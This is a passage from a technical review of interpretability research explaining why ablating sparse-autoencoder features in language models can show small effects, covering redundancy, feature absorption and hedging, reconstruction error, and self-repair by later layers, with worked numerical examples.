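| Carriers removed | Signal | Logit difference | Answer |
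|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | wrong |

Removing one or two carriers changes nothing. Removing three lowers the logit difference, but the answer changes only when all four are removed. This is the OR pattern from the earlier toy example, with more inputs.

To measure redundancy, let $L(A)$ be the drop in the output measure from ablating $A$ alone, and $L(A,B)$ the drop from ablating both $A$ and $B$. The interaction term is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

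$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

The term is zero if the two effects add up. It is positive when the carriers are redundant, because ablating both has a larger effect than the sum of ablating each alone. It is negative when the two effects overlap, as in the earlier AND pattern.

Testing pairs is not always enough. In the example, ablating any two carriers has no effect, so the interaction term for every pair is 0, just as it would be for two irrelevant features. The redundancy appears only if the researcher has already removed one of the other two carriers:

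| Other carriers already removed | $L(A)$ | $L(B)$ | $L(A,B)$ | $I(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Saturation also affects the ranking. With all four carriers present, the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation gives each carrier a score of 0. Full saturation therefore cannot explain why ablating a feature with a high gradient-times-activation score had no effect. It can explain a null result for features ranked by association or by integrated gradients along a joint path. Integrated gradients along that path would give each carrier a score of 1 here, even though removing any one of them changes nothing.

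### Sibling features

A single feature often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE trained on the same activations. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L" in an SAE for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. About 65% of the features in a larger SAE resembled one in a smaller SAE (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between decoder directions), and the rest were new. A weekday feature in the smallest SAE became separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in one with 49,152 features.

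To check whether similar features carry the same information, they also added features from the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature one. Of the 657 features without a close match in the smaller SAE, 628 improved the reconstruction. Of the 879 with a close match, 598 made it worse, because the smaller SAE already represented what they added.

But sibling features can compensate for each other's removal only if they are active at the same time. On the word "Monday", the Tuesday feature is at zero, so it cannot replace the Monday feature. Splitting a feature into alternatives like these can still make an ablation look weak on average, because a researcher who tests the Monday feature on sentences about all seven days will mostly be ablating an inactive feature. This weak average effect is not due to redundancy, and ablating the siblings as well would not reveal a hidden copy of the information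 on any one sentence.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026, not the Zhang and Wang who corrected attribution patching for curvature) describes two features that have similar effects but rarely fire together. In an SAE with about 65,000 features for Pythia-160M, one feature fires around "the" and the other around possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction at places where neither feature was active, both raised the logit of the same test token by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). In their sample, the features fired 316 and 57 times but fired together only 7 times, so each could have made up for the loss of the other only in those 7 places.

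Of the feature pairs with similar decoder directions that Zhang and Wang examined, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature fired largely within the other's positions, which makes redundancy more plausible. Near-duplicates were also more common among the features that account for most of an SAE's activation. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter by share of activation had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

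When siblings do fire together, ablating them one at a time can hide the effects of both. If either sibling is enough to activate a later feature, neither will appear to cause it. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) notes this limitation of its own method, which ablates one feature in a layer and records the features in the next.

### Features that absorb a more general one

Sometimes the only feature carrying the information is not the one whose label suggests it. Chanin and colleagues studied this with prompts that ask Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word. One feature in a layer 3 SAE fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes a little of the "starts with S" direction. The decoder direction of the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for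 S, about a fifth of the general feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the signal.

They then ablated the features active on "short" and measured the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they ablated all of that feature's contribution except the part along the probe's direction, the effect nearly disappeared. So the model was getting the first letter from the small "starts with S" component of the "short" feature.

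Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and trace it to the pressure on SAEs to use few features. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for the word and its first letter would need both to be active. If it adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature, it needs only one and loses no accuracy. If the two components are perpendicular and each has strength 1, this reduces the total activation from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. They found absorption in a toy SAE when one true feature occurred only alongside another, and in every language-model SAE they tested.

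A researcher who zeroes the "starts with S" feature on "short" will therefore see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the first letter. A better test is to ablate every active feature that has a component along the letter's direction, or to project that direction out of the whole activation vector.

### Correlated features mixed together

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem, called hedging, in SAEs with too few features. If two of the model's own variables are correlated and the SAE has a feature for only one of them, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the other variable into that feature.

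One of their toy cases has two perpendicular directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$. In 30% of inputs $f_1$ is present alone, in 10% both are present, and in the rest neither is. If the SAE's only feature points along $f_1$, it misses $f_2$ whenever $f_2$ is present, and the average squared error is 0.10. Without biases, the best direction is about $0.96f_1 + 0.29f_2$, which lowers the error to 0.07. The reconstruction gets slightly worse when $f_1$ is alone, but improves by more when both are present.

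On an input with both, this mixed feature has an activation of about 1.25. Ablating it changes the activation vector from $(1, 1)$ to

$$(1, 1) - 1.25\,(0.96, 0.29) \approx (-0.2, 0.64)$$

The ablation removes slightly too much of $f_1$ and only about a third of $f_2$. The rest of $f_2$ is in the reconstruction error, which the edit leaves in place. An output that depended on $f_2$ might well stay the same, and the dictionary would have no other feature to ablate.

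Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained dictionary, continuing the training, and checking whether the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so researchers cannot avoid both problems by changing the size.

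### Copies at other tokens

Language models often collect information about a phrase at a later token, such as a punctuation mark. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested this in Pythia-2.8B with short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. The model has to predict how one of them will feel at a party. Some attention heads get the answer from the words of the phrase "John hates parties," and others from the comma after it.

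The experiment replaced the information that heads read from these tokens with information from a story in which the preferences were reversed. It kept the attention patterns fixed, so the heads could not simply attend to other tokens:

| Information replaced at | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The phrases, but not their commas | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |
| Both | −75% |

The comma holds a copy of the sentiment. The interaction term is $75 - 38 - 37 = 0$, so the original and the copy contribute additively, and the copy is not a backup that makes the original unnecessary. Removing either one leaves about 60% of the logit difference, which could easily be enough to keep the answer the same.

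The copies became more important when irrelevant text separated the phrases from the question. In a version with full stops instead of commas and no irrelevant text, replacing the information at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing it at the phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text, the ratio rose to 1.15. An ablation at the original words could therefore have a large effect on short prompts and a smaller one on long prompts, even though the model has the same information in both.

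Projecting out the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy on real film reviews from 100% to 62% and reduced the logit difference by 71%. Projecting it out only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points and the logit difference by 18%. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* concludes that nearly half of the direction's effect goes through the commas. This is true of accuracy (18 of 38 points), but the share is about a quarter when measured by logit difference.

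### Copies in other layers

The residual stream carries most of its contents forward, so SAEs trained separately on each layer relearn much of the same information. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that a linear map plus a constant could predict much of the variance in later layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B from the activations of earlier ones. When they trained each later SAE only on what this map did not predict, its decoder directions became less alike.

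A similar feature in a later layer can preserve the output after an ablation only if it has a separate source. If it only reflects what an earlier feature added to the residual stream, ablating the earlier feature removes both. For example, an attention head before the edited layer may already have copied the information to another token, or a later layer may compute it independently from the original words.

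The interaction term helps distinguish these cases. Poduval and colleagues apply the same formula to whole layers and call the result overinteraction. They replaced the activations in four layers of Pythia-1.4B with SAE reconstructions, and compared the increase in the model's prediction loss with the sum of the increases from replacing one layer at a time. With ordinary SAEs, replacing all four layers raised the loss much less than that sum, so the difference was strongly negative. This is expected if the layers hold the same information in sequence, because whatever the first reconstruction drops is already missing when the later ones run. Independent backups would make the difference positive. The experiment is only a rough guide to feature ablations, because it replaced entire activation vectors and gave the later SAEs inputs unlike those they were trained on.

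### Information in the reconstruction error

Most careful ablations leave the reconstruction error in place, so any information it contains stays in the model. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the error contains, using SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They could partly predict the error from the activation vector, which would be impossible if it were random noise. A linear map from the activation vector explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and a linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

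They call the part that the linear map predicts the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error. Much of the linear error seems to be features the SAE has not learned yet. In the middle layers they studied, it shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the nonlinear error stays about the same size for SAEs with a similar number of active features. A new SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are modest, so the two parts may not differ in kind.

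Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction in Gemma-2-9B, the model recovered some of its lost performance, roughly in proportion to the size of that part. This shows that the error contains information the model uses, but not that it contains a copy of any particular ablated feature.

The reconstruction error could carry some of an ablated feature's signal if the autoencoder underestimates activations. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original vectors. If this came from activations that were all 10% too low, a feature with a true strength of 5 would have an activation of 4.5. Zeroing that activation would leave 0.5 units of the feature's direction in the error, but this would preserve the answer only if a weak signal were enough.

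*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second SAE on the errors that the first one makes on text from a specialised domain, to find the features it missed. A researcher could then ablate these features too. But *ScopeSAE* (2026) found that part of the error can be harmful. With its SAE design, the model predicted text better from the reconstruction than from the original activations. Putting back the part of the error that had no local effect on the prediction raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.33.

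One could test whether the error is preserving an answer by swapping it for the error from a matched prompt with a different answer. Swapping is better than deleting the error, because deletion can damage the model in unrelated ways. Calculating the interaction term requires three edited runs: one with the feature ablated, one with the error swapped, and one with both edits.

### French features and other joint ablations

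Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few tests that compare joint and single ablations of SAE features in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they found the features whose average activation was much higher on French text than on text in nine other languages. They removed the top two French features, separately and together, and measured the change in cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token).

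In some layers, removing both features raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the single effects in every layer. Deng and colleagues describe the French features as synergistic, but redundancy would also make the joint effect larger than the sum.

The choice of measure might explain the result instead. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, the logit difference is 4, and two features contribute 2 each. Their effects on the logit difference add up exactly, but their effects on the loss do not:

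| Features removed | Logit difference | Cross-entropy loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.02 | – |
| One | 2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The interaction term is 0 for the logit difference and about 0.46 for the loss. The curvature of the loss could therefore produce a positive interaction for French, where the effects were large, and almost none for Japanese, where they were close to zero. The Spanish results count somewhat against this explanation, since some of those effects were also large but roughly additive. Repeating the test with logit differences would help show whether the explanation is correct.

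An ordinary feature ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, but Deng and colleagues projected out each feature's direction. Their result is therefore about two directions, each of which may have had several sources.

A more systematic study suggests that strong redundancy among features at a single token may be uncommon. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active features at one token and removed 384 random combinations of them on each prompt. They used some of the results to estimate each feature's individual effect, then added those effects together to predict the remaining results. They ran six tasks on each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B).

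The predictions ranked the remaining combinations almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, individual effects left only about 2% of the variation unexplained. The same method would leave about 30% unexplained in the four-carrier example.

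Removing random combinations also avoids the problem with testing pairs, because it measures each interaction with many different sets of other features removed. As a test of redundancy, however, the method is limited because its summary score squares the interactions, so it does not distinguish redundant features from features that depend on each other. It also leaves all other tokens, the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged. If those were enough to produce the answer, removing any combination of the 16 features would have little effect.

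*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example where the information is spread over many units, though it studies the units of a feed-forward layer instead of SAE features. Ablating a single unit that separates function words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Projecting the corresponding direction out of the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as projecting out a random direction of equal length. The damage was also greater at function words than elsewhere, as one would expect if the model uses the distinction. These results are good evidence that the direction matters and that no single unit is responsible for it, but weaker evidence that the units hold copies of the same signal, because many small and different contributions along one direction would give the same result.

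### Steering when ablation has no effect

Some researchers respond to redundancy by giving up on ablation. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant character, the roles users assign it (such as a robot or a talking dog), and the characters in stories it writes. They found features active at the boundaries between turns or at the words "you" and "I", and wanted to know what each one did.

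They considered ablating these features but decided to steer with them because, in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature "rarely changed the behavior we knew it was tied to". They give two reasons why an ablation would miss a feature's role. The SAE may have split a representation among several features, and the model may recover the same information from other tokens. Steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies, so the remaining copies cannot mask its effect. They added and subtracted double each feature's peak activation at every token, generated 72 responses per feature, and had another language model describe how the responses had changed.

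Steering a feature can change the answer even if the model does not normally use that feature to determine it. In the four-carrier example, take a prompt where the signal is 0 and the logit difference is −1. Suppose an unrelated feature points slightly along the readout's direction and adds 0.3 to the signal at its peak. The logit difference rises to −0.4 and the answer is still wrong. At twice the peak, the feature adds 0.6, the logit difference becomes 0.2, and the answer changes. One would conclude from steering that this feature controls the answer, although it never does so on ordinary text. Che and Li's results for the unknown-entity feature show that this is a practical concern.

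Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that their steering takes the model outside its normal range, and say they chose the strength to make the effects easy to read. In a separate test, they used a quarter or half of an average peak activation and compared the features with 40 random ones. That is a better control, but the test measured changes in the model's activations, not in its behaviour.

Steering also cannot confirm their explanation for the failed ablations. If a behaviour survives because of sibling features and copies at other tokens, ablating all of these together should weaken it. The appendix describing the preliminary check reports no figures and no such joint ablation. The features may be redundant, as the authors believe, or some may be able to produce the behaviour but normally contribute little to it.

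The effects of steering individual features may not add up either, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when several features change at once. Ma and colleagues tested combinations of 16 published steering features on difficult exam questions in Llama-3.1-8B. The features' individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%.

### Redundancy as a claim to test

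When an ablation has little effect, researchers often infer redundancy without measuring it. Munigety found that removing fifteen name features from GPT-2 small had a small effect, and concluded that the model has "redundant pathways" for the task. Cho and colleagues interpret high recovery of a token's rank after an ablation as a sign of "local redundancy where other features compensate". Both explanations are plausible, but a feature that contributed little in the first place would give the same results.

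In Munigety's case, removing more features did not really test for redundancy, because each feature is specific to one name. On a prompt where the answer is "Mary", removing the features for "John" and thirteen other names together takes away little that contributed to that answer. A test of redundancy would have to remove many parts of the model that carry information about the same name.

The right joint ablation depends on where the researcher thinks the copy is:

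| Suspected carrier | What to remove along with the feature |
|---|---|
| Sibling features | Other features active at the same token with similar decoder directions |
| An absorbing feature | The narrower feature, or its component along the general direction |
| Hedging | The general direction, projected out of the whole activation vector |
| Copies at other tokens | The same information at every token where a later head could read it |
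| Copies in other layers | The matching features in other layers, especially those with a separate source |
| Reconstruction error | The error, swapped for that of a matched prompt |

Each test needs to measure the effects of ablating the feature alone, the suspected carrier alone, and both together on the same prompts. It also needs a control that pairs the feature with a random carrier of similar strength, because two large edits may push the model past a threshold even if they are unrelated. A clearly larger interaction with the suspected carrier than with the control, measured in logits, would be evidence of redundancy. If more than two carriers might be involved, the researcher should remove them in growing groups or random combinations, since testing only pairs can miss the redundancy.

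*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* meets part of this standard by ablating features jointly, but it does not report how accuracy changes when each feature is ablated alone. The large drops in accuracy could therefore have come from features that compensate for one another or from many features that contribute separately.

A positive interaction does not show when the second carrier became important. It may have been supplying the information all along, or a later layer may have started to use it only after the first was ablated. To tell which, one can hold the second carrier's contribution at its value from the unedited run while ablating the first. If the answer stays the same, the information already present in the unedited run was enough.

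## Later layers that offset the removed signal

Removing a feature can also lower the answer's logit by less than the feature contributed, because later parts of the model respond to the change. Researchers call this self-repair and detect it by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The *direct effect* is how much the component's output adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, with every later component held at its normal output. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later components recompute.

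Suppose a component adds 2 logits to the right answer directly, but ablating it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.8:

| Contribution to the right answer's logit | Normal run | After the ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated component | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later head that writes for the answer | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Later neuron that writes against the answer | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Everything else | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
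| Total | 5.0 | 4.2 | −0.8 |

The ablation removes 2 logits, and changes in later components return 1.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as this difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.8 - (-2) = 1.2$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. The name fits the head in this example better than the neuron, which only opposed the answer less than before.

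Unlike redundancy, self-repair requires later contributions to change. The two can occur together, since a backup head can only write the answer if a copy of the information survives somewhere. Holding all later components at their normal outputs during the ablation distinguishes self-repair from redundancy. This would raise the loss in the table from 0.8 to 2, but in the four-carrier example, removing one carrier would still have no effect.

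### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-documented case came from the IOI task. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for attention heads that directly affect the logits. They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that bypass other heads. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the logit difference the most, by attending to the right name and copying it. Two "negative name movers", heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer.head), lowered it by reducing the logit of the name they attended to.

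When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They then repeated the search without the name movers and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects, which they called backup name movers. Before the knockout, only four of these heads closely resembled name movers, while two copied both names equally and two favored the wrong name. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, had made the model robust to missing parts.

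In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured a layer's direct effect on the model's top token by multiplying the layer's output by the unembedding matrix, with the final normalization held fixed. They measured its total effect by replacing that output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation can also break later components.

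One study compared every later layer's direct effect on the top token's logit before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The mix varied with depth, and at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

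### Rescaling and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda extended this to individual attention heads and ordinary text. They ablated heads in several model families by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Self-repair partly offset the ablation of many heads in later layers. This happened even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after that layer's heads.

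The final normalization divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes, the effect on the right token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

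If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 10 and ablating it makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, so the 2% change in scale restores 38% of the loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on another text, 99% when they used the mean, and 100% when they used zero.

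They estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but advise treating this figure as rough. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% in the calculation because the raw fractions were often extreme. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Rescaling matters much less for a logit difference. If the wrong token in the example has a logit of 7, the ablation reduces the difference from 3 to $1.02 \times (9.5 - 7) = 2.55$. Without rescaling, the difference would be 2.5, so rescaling recovers only a tenth of the loss. Rescaling also multiplies all the logits by the same positive number (leaving aside the constant that some models add after normalizing), so it cannot change which token is ahead. The final normalization therefore does not explain why an ablation leaves the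 model's answer unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda call their other mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one reads that signal and writes −0.7. Removing the early component also removes the −0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found neurons like this in the MLP layer after a head in Pythia-160M. On most of the tokens they examined, the neuron that compensated most had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. A few neurons often provided much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated most varied between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

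Attention heads can also offset the removed signal. One of the IOI circuit's negative name movers, head 10.7, suppresses tokens that the model is already predicting, so it suppresses less when the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair in one setting to this behaviour, and gives evidence from the model's weights that self-repair relies on more than this behaviour.

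Self-repair varied by token, from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is partial, noisy and "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". They also suggest, more speculatively, that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If one head fails to copy a name, the error is still there for a later head to reduce. They note in support that the backup name movers begin copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to be self-repaired at all.

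### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, later components that seem to react to an ablation operate as they always do, and their contributions change only because their input has changed. An ordinary ablation can't show this because it compares only two states, with and without the component, so Ahmad et al. vary the signal by degrees.

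Their task is to judge statements true or false. Each true statement has a false partner with the same wording except for one detail. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two MLP neurons, the "core", that account for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2$ and the difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, they set the neuron to

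$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The dose $\lambda$ is +1 in the normal run, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 when it has its partner's value. Setting the neuron to any other value $v$ gives $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$.

By this measure, standard ablations do quite different things. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

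| Ablation | New value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Value from another true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Value from another false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Here only setting the neuron to its mean removes the signal. Setting it to zero more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Using the mean gives a dose of 0 only on average, and in the experiments it sometimes produced doses as large as 5.1. This happens because the dose is calculated by dividing by $\Delta$, which is small when the two activations are close together.

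At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other components contributed to the right verdict. Most of these components were single neurons, and the rest were other directions taken from the weights of attention heads and MLP layers. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had received the same dose, and recorded how far the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts fell. This contribution $E_r$ is positive if component $r$ supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that it follows a straight line, at least approximately:

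$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is component $r$'s contribution from information that does not come from the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the core's signal affects the verdict through component $r$. A component with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight.

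One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B has a constant of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. Its line gives these contributions:

| Dose | State of the core's signal | Neuron's contribution | Change from the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | normal | −0.79 | – |
| +½ | halved | −0.59 | +0.20 |
| 0 | removed | −0.39 | +0.40 |
| −½ | half reversed | −0.19 | +0.60 |
| −1 | fully reversed | 0.00 | +0.80 |

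The neuron opposes the right verdict even in the normal run, by about 0.4 logits for each unit of the core's signal and by another 0.39 for other reasons. At dose 0, the core's signal is gone and only the second part of this opposition remains, so the neuron's contribution rises by 0.40 logits. This rise would look like a repair to a researcher who compared only these two runs, because it occurs just as the model loses an important signal.

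### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues used only the components' weights to select those that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 that come after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The proportion of counterweights may differ among components selected another way.

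They fitted each line to three doses (+1, 0 and −1), then tested its predictions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is evidence against backups that switch on only when the signal drops below some level. It does not show that the relationship is exactly straight, since the new doses lay between the old ones. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, and even joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments did better than the line. Beyond −1, the responses level off and most components no longer follow their lines.

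A separate result suggests that the coupling exists before any intervention. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output direction tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), and one can compute this alignment without running the model. However, the alignment correlated about as well with the component's contribution in the normal run, so it may not be specific to the slope.

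Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the final normalization could explain the change in contribution. For one neuron in each of three models, it could account for at most 4.5% of the change, and in half the cases it would have pushed the contribution in the opposite direction. It also could not explain changes of sign, because rescaling cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one. On true statements, a neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −1.42 in the normal run to +0.47 with the core's signal reversed. These figures are compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which came from deleting components, an edit that usually shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead swapped in a partner's value, which need not shorten it, and they say that their check does not apply to deletions.

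Finally, they tested the law on the IOI circuit, where other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the heads. They varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in the two layers above. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: five backup name movers, the remaining name mover, and head 10.7. The slope for head 10.7 was −0.89, seven times the next largest in magnitude. Two of the other three did not respond measurably. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once they included head 10.7 in the core. The result is somewhat fragile. When they refitted the lines without the normal run, two of the heads no longer passed the test, and a head in layer 8, which the intervention cannot affect, began to pass.

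### One mechanism or several?

The dose law may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. If a researcher replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a randomly chosen statement, the dose depends on which statement is chosen. In the Mistral example, a value from the same class of statement leaves the later neuron's contribution near −0.79, while a value from the opposite class raises it to about 0. The measured repair on the same prompt could therefore be 0 or 0.8 logits, even though the model's response follows a fixed rule.

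These results are still far from showing that a single mechanism explains all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task, at the single token where the model outputs its verdict. Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, where prompts have no matched counterparts and there is therefore no obvious unit of dose. Normalization is a separate mechanism when researchers delete components. A component that becomes active only after an ablation would not follow the line, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out such components.

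A negative slope also does not always mean that a component opposes the answer. Another Mistral neuron, in layer 24, has a constant of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing in the normal run, about 0.10 when the core's signal is removed, and 0.19 when the signal is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, which would mean that two opposite influences happen to cancel in the normal run. But a backup that responds in proportion to the loss would produce the same line. Strengthening the core's signal to a dose of, say, +1.5 could distinguish the two, but the experiments did not include this. If the fitted line holds at that dose, the neuron would oppose the verdict by about 0.04 logits, while an idle backup would stay near zero.

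The total effect of an ablation understates what the removed component contributed in the normal run, whether the later component opposes the removed component or acts as its backup. The distinction matters more for claims about how the model works than for interpreting the ablation, because an opposing component is not a second source of the answer.

### Does this happen with SAE features?

These experiments removed attention layers, heads, neurons or other directions taken from the model's weights, so applying their results to SAE features is an inference. McGrath and colleagues listed whether features show a Hydra effect as an open question, and no published study appears to have compared direct and total effects to measure self-repair after ablating SAE features. Self-repair is another possible explanation for the recovery of token ranks that Cho and colleagues found.

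The inference is plausible because later layers read the residual stream as a whole. If head 10.7 responds to a name's direction in that stream, its response should shrink whether the researcher removes a name mover's output or an SAE feature that represents the same name. Zeroing a feature that is active on one prompt and off on its partner gives a dose of −1. For example, with activations of 5 and 0, the midpoint is 2.5 and the difference is −5, so the dose is $2 \times 2.5 / (-5) = -1$. This is the same as swapping in the partner's value and lies just inside the range where the law held. If the law applies to SAE features, a counterweight's contribution should rise by twice the size of its slope.

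Steering experiments offer related evidence. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering with an SAE feature pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic, but the model sometimes returned to the subject partway through its answer. The paper identified 26 features associated with these corrections, which fired 4.4 times as strongly during the off-topic passages as in ordinary answers. Ablating them made the corrections rarer, while ablating random features with similar activity did not (the rate went from 3.8% to 4.2%). So SAE features can help offset an intervention. But this correction happens over many generated words and responds to an added signal, whereas self-repair happens within a single pass through the model after a signal is removed.

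Any compensation by later layers is not always enough to preserve the correct answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, the model failed on most prompts after nine in-context learning features were removed, even though the later layers could respond to the removal.

### Tests that expose compensation

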